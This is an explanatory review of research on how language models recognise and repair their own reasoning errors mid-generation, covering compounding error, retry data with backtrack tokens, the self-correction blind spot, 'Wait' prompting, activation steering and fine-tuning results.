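# Teaching language models to backtrack and fix their own mistakes within a single generation

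## Why a wrong step persists, and what correcting it mid-generation means

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token based only on the text so far, called the prefix. The software then picks one token and adds it to the end of the prefix. In ordinary generation, a token stays in the prefix once it has been added.

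A model corrects a mistake within a single generation when it signals that an earlier step was wrong and replaces that step before the output ends. Researchers have tried to teach models this using example texts that contain errors and their corrections, special tokens that undo text, and reinforcement learning.

### How one wrong number carries forward

A shop receives 3 boxes of 12 pens, sells 8 pens and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does it fill? A correct solution runs 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 8 = 28, then 28 ÷ 4 = 7. Suppose the model writes 24 instead of 28. The natural continuation is 24 ÷ 4 = 6, which gives an answer of 6 bags. The division is correct for 24 and the result is a whole number, so nothing in the last step reveals the earlier mistake.

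The probability that a model assigns to a text x of n tokens is a product with one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Once a model has mistakenly written "36 − 8 = 24", the probability of every later token is conditioned on that 24. In most worked solutions, each line uses the result of the line before, so the model gives "24 ÷ 4" a high probability as a continuation and "that should be 28" a low one. This can happen even if the model would subtract 8 from 36 correctly when asked separately.

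Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that models can commit to a wrong answer and then justify it with claims they can separately recognise as false. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 multi-step yes/no questions, and both models gave the Yes or No in their first token more than 95% of the time. GPT-4, for instance, wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, then supported the answer with the false factorisation 13 × 745. When asked about such supporting claims in a fresh session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so missing knowledge cannot explain most of these false claims.

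In the pen example, a later step inherits a wrong number. Errors in the prefix can also make new errors more likely, an effect that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured separately in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary of words and integers and asked for a running total on each turn. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of wrong totals, and scored only whether the model correctly updated the previous total at turn 100, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. It did not fall in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be because these models were trained with reinforcement learning, or because their earlier reasoning was removed from the context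 before each new turn. If the removal explains the result, the result is weak evidence about a single long output, where the earlier reasoning stays.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides more direct evidence on single outputs by examining long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. At 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. Larger models still made fewer unsupported claims, but the ratio rose because their error rate fell faster after a supported claim (from 0.74 to 0.29) than after an unsupported one.

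### The next-token loss and the mask

Standard training minimises the next-token loss, which adds up how improbable the model found each token of a training text:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Both the prefix and the token to be predicted come from the training text, regardless of what the model would have written. Pretraining applies this loss to a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies it to example outputs that developers want the model to imitate.

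A direct way to teach correction is to include corrections in the training examples, such as "36 − 8 = 24. That is wrong: 36 − 8 = 28. 28 ÷ 4 = 7." Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, call this retry data, in which a wrong step is followed immediately by an error signal and the right step. But the sum in the loss formula includes the log-probability of "24" after "36 − 8 =", so lowering the loss raises that probability and teaches the model to make the mistake as well as correct it.

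Loss masking is the usual remedy. Each token gets a weight mₜ of 0 or 1:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With mₜ = 0 on "24" and 1 elsewhere, training no longer pushes the model to write 24. The number stays in the prefix of every later token, though, so the model still learns to follow it with "That is wrong". Where the masked stretch ends matters. If it also covers "That is wrong", the model practises writing 28 after an error but never practises signalling one, and Ye and colleagues ask whether such training would amount to anything more than training on the correct step. They also point out that errors and corrections alternate within a solution, which makes the errors alone hard to mask. (In their own experiments the mask turned out to be unnecessary.)

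### Why correct examples give little practice in recovery

Ordinary text contains few corrections of this kind. As Ye and colleagues observe, a writer who notices a mistake in an article deletes it before readers see it. A model trained on such text gets many examples of "36 − 8 = 28" but almost none of what to write after an error like "36 − 8 = 24".

Uncorrected errors matter more the longer the task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and no error is ever repaired, the chance of getting through t steps is pᵗ. At 99% per step, that chance drops below one half after 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues use this formula as an illustration and state that it assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction. Their own experiment shows that the formula is too optimistic for many models, because their accuracy per step falls as the task goes on. Training models to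 correct their errors is an attempt to improve on the success rate the formula gives when no error is repaired.

The same problem arose earlier in robotics, in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out the theory of compounding error in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a learner errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in expectation over T steps on its own. This is because one mistake may take it into situations that no demonstration covered, where its probability of error is no longer limited to ε.

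In an example from sequence prediction due to Kääriäinen, a learner that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous output can make about 29 errors in 100 steps when it has to build on its own outputs. If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be 1.

Ross and colleagues also give the conditions for avoiding this quadratic growth. If ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it gets into itself, the expected extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. Written reasoning should often meet that condition, since one sentence is enough to replace 24 with 28. The learner must also be trained on the situations it gets into itself. Their algorithm DAgger does this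 by running the learner, asking the expert for the right action in every situation that came up, adding the answers to the training data and training again.

Language models can be trained on two kinds of error. Researchers or their programs insert injected errors into a text, while the model being trained makes on-policy errors in its own output. DAgger corresponds to collecting on-policy errors and attaching corrections to them. Injected errors are much easier to produce, but they may differ from the errors the model makes in use, a gap known as distribution mismatch.

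Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own (on-policy) errors without an expert. The model writes complete solutions, and a program gives each one a reward, commonly 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of the solutions that scored well, and a solution in which the model makes a mistake and recovers receives the full reward. But the reward does not identify which step failed, and it can only strengthen corrections that the model already writes occasionally.

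Developers often add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the same model before RL. Training then maximises

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R(y) is the reward for output y, π the model in training, π₀ the reference model and β the price of moving away from it. The penalty guards against degenerate outputs that happen to earn reward. It also holds down large changes of behaviour, and starting to write corrections where the reference model hardly ever does is one of those.

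### Three procedures under one name

The literature uses "self-correction" for procedures that differ in what happens to the wrong text.

To correct a mistake within a single output, the model writes "That is wrong" and continues with the right step. The incorrect 24 stays in the prefix, so the model has to continue from the corrected 28 with both numbers in its context.

Other systems give the model a special backtrack token to mark earlier text as abandoned. In some, a program then deletes that text, and in others the text stays in the context. Deletion stops the 24 from influencing later steps, but it also returns the model to the point where it went wrong, with nothing in the prefix to steer it elsewhere unless the system keeps some trace of the failed attempt.

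The name also covers cases where the model finishes its answer, a user or a program asks it to review the answer, and it writes another. SCoRe, which uses RL to train models over a first and a second attempt, is an example. This is not strictly correction within one generation, because the first answer is complete before any correction begins and the request comes from outside the model. Ye and colleagues note that correcting an error at once avoids generating the tokens that would otherwise follow from it, as well as making extra calls to the model.

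### Recognising an error and repairing it

All of these procedures need both recognition, which is signalling that a step is wrong, and correction, which is replacing it with a right one. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested the two separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators labelled four of the five tasks and agreed almost perfectly. Models then had to name the step with the first mistake or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% right overall, while PaLM 2 got about 25% right on its own solutions.

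To test correction, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. A program removed the mistaken step and everything after it, had the model write that step again with more randomness, and let it continue to the end. The new step was often identical to the old one, so the program sampled up to eight versions to find a different one. As a control, it also restarted solutions from randomly chosen places.

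| Task | Mistakes located by GPT-4, checking step by step | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 44% | 24% | 12% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 65% | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 68% | 37% | 22% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 43% | 18% | 11% |
| Matching brackets | 44% | 18% | 5% |

Giving the model the true location of a mistake worked better than giving it a random one on every task, and Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck. But most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location. The method also made up to 11% of right answers wrong, which matters more for better models. On the shuffled-objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculated that it would raise a model with 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one with 99% accuracy to 92.8%. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026)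 remark in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that success from a correct prefix is perhaps unsurprising, since it takes only the ability to solve the problem in the first place.

Models have since become better at locating errors. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the first error in olympiad-level proofs written by leading models, a far harder task than checking word sorting. On a 100-point score that requires accuracy on both flawed and sound proofs, GPT-5 reached 69.7 and the older GPT-4.1 only 21.3. The format of the reasoning also matters. Samanta and colleagues had models write their reasoning as separate steps and then name the first bad step in solutions known to be wrong. Cutting back to that point left an error-free prefix in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% for continuous text, as judged by the consensus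 of three other models. A restart from an error-free prefix was two to four times as likely to succeed.

In that experiment, the models were still told that something was wrong. When they had to judge this themselves, with a single check each round, the procedure made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and fixed 6.2% of the wrong ones. Reverting to the first answer in doubtful cases made the net effect positive.

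Better error detection does not always lead to better correction, either. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors yet corrected 29.1% when asked to try again, presumably by solving the problem afresh. Hints based on the model's own guess about where the error was cut the correction rate to 12.8%. This is compatible with the 2023 result, where the location given was always right, because a wrong hint leads the model to change a correct step and leave the real error in place.

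Tests with injected errors can also overstate how well models recover from their own errors. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in models' reasoning on grade-school problems. Three models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55–78% of cases, their reasoning ended in a wrong result but their final answer was still right. Without planted errors, the smallest of the three reached a wrong result in its reasoning on 17.5% of the problems, and its final answer was right on only about one in nine of those. Part of that gap must come from the difficulty of the problems, since a model's own errors occur mostly on problems it finds hard, while the planted errors were mostly in problems it could already solve.

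## Models that correct an error in a user's text but not in their own

A model may leave a mistake in its output because it can't recognize the mistake or because it doesn't use its ability to do so. The first problem calls for a more capable model, while the second might only require triggering an ability the model already has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates the two by planting the same error in the user's text and in the model's own output.

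Chat models process a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing which parts are the user's and which are the model's. Tsui either put an error in the user's message and let the model reply (the external condition), or put it in the model's own reply and let the model continue from there (the internal condition). In the simplest example, the question was 1 + 1 and the supplied answer was 3. When the 3 was in the user's message, the model replied that this was incorrect and that the answer is 2, but when the 3 was in its own reply, the model ended its turn without correcting it.

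Tsui measures the gap as a ratio, the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) ÷ (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of problems where the model still reaches the right final answer. On one set of grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an accuracy of 0.652 with the error in the user's message and 0.019 with the error in its own reply. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971. A value of 1 would mean that it never recovered from an error in its own reply.

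A model can have a high ratio and still perform poorly in both conditions. On a harder set, the same model scored 0.181 when the error came from the user and 0.020 when the error was its own, which gives a blind spot of 0.889. It failed on more than four in five problems even with the user's errors.

### Results on three datasets

The benchmark has three parts. SCLI5 contains trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each worked solution to a grade-school math problem: a misreading of the problem, a bad plan or a slip in execution. A second model checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC uses real mistakes that a language model made on harder math problems, but these are still injected errors for the models under test because another model wrote them.

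The 2026 revision of the paper covers 14 open-source non-reasoning models, which answer without first writing out long reasoning. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Dataset | Examples | Error in the model's reply | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 49.9% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 18.3% | 88.1% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 20.0% | 62.0% |

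Models differed widely. When the error was in its own reply, Llama 4 Scout got 97.6% of the SCLI5 questions right, while Qwen3-14B got 0.4%. Two closed models that allowed the experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had average blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. The gap also appeared outside mathematics, averaging 62.8% for four models on two of the puzzle types that Tyen and colleagues collected. Neither more random sampling nor a higher length limit for PRM800K-SC answers changed the conclusion.

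The two conditions differ in the error's position in the conversation as well as its role label. A user's message calls for a reply, so the model starts a new turn and can begin by assessing what the user wrote. When the model has just written "The answer is 3" in its own turn, the most natural continuation is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of these two differences, and so makes claims about "conversational role" and not about whether models recognise their own writing.

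Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the label's effect in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. In one condition, they planted a false claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In the others, they gave the same instruction but also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a memory block. They tested 12 combinations of model and task with 30 problems each, using only problems where the model had failed to correct the claim before the audit. With the most effective label, the share of replies that explicitly rejected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in the ten combinations where the effect was statistically significant.

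Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, which could explain the rise in explicit rejections without any effect of the label. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, explicit rejections rose by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. They also tried to separate the effect of the label from the effect of setting the claim apart. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim in 16.7% of cases with the audit instruction alone, 40.0% when the repeated claim was wrapped in tags with no role attached, and 70.0% when it was placed in a memory block.

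These labels hardly changed the share of correct final answers, because the models often recomputed the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Chen and colleagues' results support the idea that the role label matters, but they do not reproduce the 64.5% gap, because Tsui's score counts final answers.

### Correction words in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples developers use to fine-tune chat models. To test this, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, including "Wait", "But", "However", "No" and "Hmm". In five widely used datasets for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the median example contained none of these words, and the 95th percentile was one. The median was 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3, two datasets of traces written by reasoning models.

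These are counts per example, so some of the difference must come from the much greater length of reasoning traces. "But" and "However" also have many uses besides correction. Still, on GSM8K-SC, the models' replies contained 179.5% more of these words when the error was in the user's message than when it was in the model's own reply.

A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two passes on 5,306 short traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%.

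| Dataset | Error in own reply, before → after | Error in user's message, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 0.829 → 0.088 |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 0.971 → 0.347 |
| PRM800K-SC | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 0.889 → 0.212 |

Most of this drop comes from the model correcting more of the errors in its own reply. But on the first two datasets the model also got worse at correcting errors in the user's message, which lowers the ratio further. If accuracy on users' errors had stayed at 65.2% on GSM8K-SC, the blind spot there would have ended at 0.443 instead of 0.347.

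More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model is very unlikely to have learned the missing arithmetic from them. As a control, Tsui trained on the same data with the corrections removed and concluded that they account for a large share of the improvement. The control was imperfect because the remaining solutions to multiple-choice questions still involved ruling out wrong options, which resembles trying an answer and correcting it.

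Two larger-scale models showed a similar effect. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 600,000 reasoning traces, and their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the ordinary chat versions. On two of the three datasets, the larger model was slightly better at correcting errors in its own reply than errors in users' text. The traces also taught the models to reason at length, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the corrections alone. Both results show that training on traces rich in corrections can reduce the blind spot, but they don't prove that a lack of corrections caused it.

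### Appending "Wait"

Tsui added the word "Wait" to models' replies after the planted error and let them continue. This cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Average accuracy rose from 49.9% to 95.7% on SCLI5, from 18.3% to 79.6% on GSM8K-SC and from 20.0% to 50.4% on PRM800K-SC. "But" and "However" also helped, but less, with accuracy of about 60% on GSM8K-SC.

Tsui chose the word "Wait" because several reasoning models often begin with it when they continue from an error. QwQ-32B did so on 72.5% of the GSM8K-SC problems. Reasoning models, many of them trained with RL, had small or even negative blind spots. Qwen3-32B allows a direct comparison because it can run with or without its reasoning mode. Averaged over the three datasets, its accuracy after an error in its own reply was 4.5% without the mode and 89.4% with it. Adding "Wait" raised its accuracy without the mode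 to 79.3%.

These results are good evidence that the models could already make the correction. They are much weaker evidence about whether the models can recognize an error, since Tsui added "Wait" only after text that was known to be wrong. "Wait" is itself a hint that something needs another look, and the experiment did not measure how often it would make a model abandon a correct step. A system that inserts "Wait" in practice would have to decide where to put it or accept false alarms.

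Chen and colleagues argue that the role label matters more than the word "Wait". When they repeated the false claim in a user's message, leaving out "Wait" worked at least as well as including it in 10 of their 12 combinations. This is compatible with Tsui's result because a user's message already presents the claim as something to respond to, whereas Tsui placed "Wait" in the model's own reply, where nothing else interrupted the continuation.

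### Changing the role inside the model

Tsui also changed the effect of the role label without changing any text. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates. Tsui recorded these numbers at the last token of the planted error, once with the error in the model's reply (internal) and once with it in the user's message (external), and averaged the difference over N examples:

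d = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ,internal − hᵢ,external)

Tsui then put the error back into the model's reply and subtracted a multiple of d from the activations at that token, in layer 13 only. This technique, called activation steering, moves the model's internal state towards what it would have been if the user had written the error.

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K-SC, subtracting three times d raised accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, and subtracting five times d raised it to 31.4%. Random changes of the same size left accuracy below 3%, and adding d reduced it to almost zero. For Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting five times d raised accuracy from 19.0% to 60.8%. Subtracting the difference that Tsui computed on GSM8K-SC also improved correction on the other datasets, except for Qwen on SCLI5, where the gap was already small.

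The role label therefore has a causal effect on correction in these two models, but steering left both well below the accuracy they reached when the error was in the user's message (65.2% for Llama and 89.5% for Qwen). Strong steering could also lower accuracy. On SCLI5, Llama fell from 48.6% at three times d to 27.3% at five times d. At the higher strength, it occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new reply before making its correction, as if it were answering a user's message.

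"Wait" seems to work by a different mechanism from steering. It moved the internal state towards the external condition by only 0.09 times d in Llama and 0.01 times d in Qwen, far less than steering required. Tsui suggests that models may have learned in pretraining that words like "Wait" tend to come before a re-examination.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that models fail to correct their own errors when their internal dynamics amplify them. They write hₜ for the model's internal state at step t and define

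F = J_T × … × J₁, where Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁

Each Jₜ is a matrix that describes how a small change in one state affects the next, and F combines these effects over T steps. The theory depends on the spectral radius ρ of F, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. When F is applied repeatedly, disturbances shrink toward zero if ρ is below 1, and some grow if ρ is above 1.

Petrova and Vejsiu assume that each state equals the previous one plus a smooth update, that the matrices Jₜ have bounded size, and that F has a single leading eigenvalue. For RL, they also assume that the size of each training update is limited. From these assumptions, they derive that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ ≥ 1. A word such as "Wait" should restore correction when κ, the relative size of the disturbance it causes, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). They also predict that fine-tuning on error-free examples keeps ρ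 at 1 or above, that RL brings it below 1, and that the same rule holds for image and video generators that work step by step.

The measurements they report are consistent with this. Two ordinary chat models had ρ of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60%, while two reasoning models had ρ of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10%. They count one of the reasoning models as trained by RL, but it is a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, and DeepSeek made those by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

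The derivation has more serious problems. It treats a user's error as a fixed token and the model's own error as a disturbance of the internal state, but Tsui's benchmark inserts both as fixed tokens, so the theory cannot explain the difference between the two conditions. The assumption about updates is also doubtful, because in a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, states build up by addition from layer to layer, not from token to token.

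The rule for "Wait" is internally inconsistent. The theory predicts a blind spot exactly when ρ is 1 or more, but the threshold is then zero or negative, so any added word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu match the rule to Tsui's "Wait" result by setting ρ to 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot. They also state in the theorem that κ must be above the threshold, but derive in the proof that it must be below.

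Some of the reported data are also inconsistent. The main results, which supposedly cover all four text models, give a blind spot of 64.5% without intervention and 6.9% with "Wait". The first figure is Tsui's average for a different set of 14 models, and the second is what remains after Tsui's 89.3% reduction. The four models' own blind spots average about 36%. The measurements therefore give little support to the theory, and its central proofs do not hold.

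### Errors the models made themselves

All the blind-spot figures above come from injected errors. Tsui argues that this choice is justified because a model that leaves its own error uncorrected may simply lack the knowledge to fix it. Tsui also tested how far the finding extends to errors the models made themselves (on-policy errors), using existing collections of answers in which Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had left mistakes uncorrected on mathematics or factual questions. Tsui showed each model its own errors in a user's message.

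The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B had recovered from 65.2% of the injected GSM8K-SC errors when they came from the user, but it recovered from only 9.9% of its own errors on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions. Leaving out the two hardest sources of problems raised that only to 12.4%. Moving an error into the user's message therefore helps these small models correct far fewer natural mistakes than planted ones.

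Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of uncorrected errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The remaining errors are ambiguous, since a model may fail to use what it knows even when the error comes from a user. However, the range could overstate the effect of the role label, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by chance and the test did not include a condition in which the models just retried the problem.

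There is also evidence that tests with injected errors can understate how hard it is for models to correct their own mistakes. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write software patches and rate whether they were correct. They scored the ratings by the chance that a working patch was rated higher than a faulty one. The score was 0.99 when models rated their own patches in a fresh conversation, as part of a user's message, but 0.89 when they gave the rating in the same reply as the patch. Across the study's tasks, self-attribution bias was strongest for text that the model had just written and weak or absent for text by others.

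Tsui's fine-tuned model faced only planted errors, so its 76.0% improvement may not carry over to mistakes the model makes itself. Other researchers have found that training on injected errors can fail to teach a model to correct its own.

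## Pretraining on solutions that contain errors and corrections

Tsui tested models already pretrained on huge amounts of web text, so Tsui could not control how many corrections their training data contained. Ye and colleagues controlled this by training small models from scratch on math problems generated by a program. The program can also insert an error at a chosen step, supply the right continuation and check every line of a model's solution. They could therefore directly compare models pretrained on error-free solutions with models pretrained on retry data, which contains errors followed by corrections.

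### Problems as a graph of quantities

The problems come from iGSM, a synthetic imitation of grade-school word problems that Ye and colleagues introduced in a companion paper. Each problem describes how some quantities depend on others, with the sentences in random order, and the task is to find one of those quantities. In a very small example, each shelf in a library might hold 15 atlases and 4 more novels than atlases. The library has 5 shelves, and the task is to find how many books it has.

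These quantities form a graph, with an arrow from A to B wherever B depends on A. The number of novels depends on the number of atlases, the books per shelf depend on both, and the books per library depend on the books per shelf and the number of shelves. A model can compute a quantity only after computing everything that quantity depends on. Some quantities, such as the books per shelf, do not appear in the text, so the model must have learned that atlases and novels are both books.

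Arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts, and 15 + 19 = 34 becomes 11. This keeps the calculations easy, and the hard part is choosing the next step.

Each step opens by naming a quantity, as in "Define Shelf's Book as", and the most common mistake is to name one that cannot be computed yet. Larger models make similar mistakes. In an example from Ye and colleagues, GPT-4o had to add up the weights of nested boxes and gave the weight of one box without including the box inside it.

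To make retry data, the program inserts wrong names at the start of steps. With probability r, the retry rate, it adds the name of a randomly chosen quantity that is not yet computable, followed by a special token, [BACK]. It then draws again with the same probability, so a step has r/(1 − r) wrong names on average, which is 0.25 at a retry rate of 20% and 1 at a rate of 50%. A solution to the library problem could look like this:

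> Define Shelf's Atlas as a; so a = 15. **Define Shelf's Book as [BACK].** Define Shelf's Novel as n; so n = 4 + a = 4 + 15 = 19. Define Shelf's Book as b; so b = a + n = 15 + 19 = 11. Define Library's Shelf as s; so s = 5. Define Library's Book as t; so t = s * b = 5 * 11 = 9. Answer: 9.

The solution names the books per shelf before computing the number of novels, which that quantity depends on, so [BACK] follows the name. The abandoned words stay in the context. The model learns through the ordinary next-token loss to write [BACK] after naming a quantity that cannot be computed yet, and then to name another.

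Every error in this data is just a wrong name, so the model does not have to undo a wrong number, as in the pen example, or trace a mistake back through several steps.

### Detecting an error and generating the step again

Before turning to retry data, Ye and colleagues examined models trained only on correct solutions. They froze each model and trained a probe, which consisted of a linear classifier on the last layer and a small adjustment to the input embeddings. Right after the name of a quantity, the probe used the model's internal state to predict whether that quantity was computable.

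Over all quantities, the probe was right 99% of the time, even on problems with 32 operations. It did much worse on the model's real mistakes. Ye and colleagues took only the wrong solutions and checked the first quantity in each that the model had named too early. The probe flagged 57% to 77% of these quantities, depending on the problems' difficulty and format. The later study summarizes this as about 60%.

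The probe does better than a coin flip, which would catch half of the errors but also flag half of the correct steps. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model's state often shows "regret" once it has written a quantity's name. They suggest that the model has to consider many candidates before it names a quantity, but can focus on a single one afterwards.

The drop from 99% still matters for any system that relies on such a detector. The 99% figure comes mostly from quantities that the model would never have chosen. Its on-policy errors are harder to detect, because a model is most likely to name a quantity too early when its internal state already wrongly represents that quantity as computable. A detector can therefore be almost perfect on arbitrary errors and still miss 23% to 43% of the errors that the model makes itself.

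Ye and colleagues then used the probe during generation. Whenever it flagged a step, their program cut the text back to the end of the previous sentence and sampled the step again, up to ten times per solution. On the hardest problems, this raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, for example from 78% to 80%. Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and extends the most probable ones, brought no noticeable improvement even with 32 partial solutions.

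Missed errors can explain only part of why the gain was so small. On the problems where accuracy rose from 78% to 80%, the probe had flagged about 70% of the premature names. If every flagged step had led to a correct solution, about 70% of the 22% of solutions that were originally wrong could have been fixed, raising accuracy by about 15 points. The new samples must often have been wrong too, and each one gave the probe another chance to miss an error.

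A perfect detector, which used the true dependency graph, helped considerably more. On the model's own errors, the imperfect detector was roughly 60% accurate and the perfect one 100%, although Ye and colleagues describe the difference as 99% versus 100%.

### The gain from retry data

For the main experiment, Ye and colleagues pretrained models with the GPT-2 architecture and about 124 million parameters. They used two levels of difficulty and placed the question either before or after the problem description. Medium models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on problems with up to 23. Hard models were trained on problems with up to 21 operations and tested on problems with up to 32. Each test had 4,096 problems, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct.

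All models at a given level trained on the same number of tokens, about 39 billion at the medium level. Errors make solutions longer, so the models given retry data trained on fewer problems. They also used a learning rate that Ye and colleagues had tuned for error-free data. Both choices favored the models trained on error-free data, but the retry models did better. The table gives accuracy on the longest problems.

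| Problems | Error-free data | Retry rate 5% | Retry rate 20% | Retry rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, question last | 77.7% | 83.9% | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| Medium, question first | 78.3% | 78.8% | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| Hard, question last | 84.0% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 93.9% |
| Hard, question first | 85.3% | 86.3% | 92.1% | 93.7% |

At a retry rate of 50%, the share of wrong solutions in the first row fell from 22.3% to 6.4%. The gain was small on problems as short as those in training, where models trained on error-free solutions already solved over 99%. Masking the wrong names made little difference. At moderate retry rates, the models trained on errors and corrections seldom wrote [BACK], and they still avoided nearly all unnecessary computations.

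Every error in these models' training data was injected, but in the test they had to deal with their own errors. The study is therefore evidence that practice on injected errors can carry over to a model's own errors, at least when both are of the same kind. By contrast, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that such practice did not carry over in small pretrained models fine-tuned on injected errors.

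It is less clear that correction accounts for the whole gain. Each wrong name followed by [BACK] also labels a quantity as not yet computable, which ordinary solutions never do. Retry data could therefore teach a model to choose the right quantity on its first attempt. Ye and colleagues argue that correction is a distinct skill because neither beam search nor regeneration achieved a similar gain. That result rules out random resampling as an explanation, but not better first choices. Preventing a trained model from writing [BACK] and measuring how far its accuracy falls would help separate the effect of correction from that of better first choices.

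The size of the gain is also uncertain. Each result in Ye and colleagues' table is the best from two training runs and two ways of generating the solution. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, retrained the medium model on error-free data with the same recipe. On problems with 23 operations, only 39.7% of its solutions were correct in every step, compared with the 76.8% Ye and colleagues reported in the companion paper. The share of correct final answers differed by ten percentage points between the first and second runs, and training for twice as long hardly helped.

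Puduppully and colleagues did not train on retry data, so they did not test the gain from it. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain all of the gain, since every retry rate from 5% to 50% beat error-free training in all four rows. But two runs of the same recipe differed by ten points, so the 16-point gain is only a rough estimate.

### Why low-rank fine-tuning failed

Developers usually start from a model that someone else has pretrained, so Ye and colleagues also tried to add the skill afterwards. They took models pretrained on error-free solutions and trained them further on retry data, mostly using LoRA, whose addition to a weight matrix W is the product of two smaller matrices, B and A:

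W′ = W + BA

In these models, W is a 768 by 768 matrix, so B is 768 by r and A is r by 768. Here r is the rank of the addition, not the retry rate. At rank 8, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of the 589,824 in W.

LoRA fine-tuning did not work well. With a retry rate of 20% and no masking, accuracy on the longest medium problems with the question last fell from 77.7% to 63.3% at rank 4 and rose only to 78.8% at rank 256. The medium models received as many tokens in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so a lack of data does not explain the result. Masking the errors prevented most of the drop in accuracy at low ranks but did not produce a large gain. In a few cases, models fine-tuned with a very high rank, masking, and a retry rate of 50% beat the original model.

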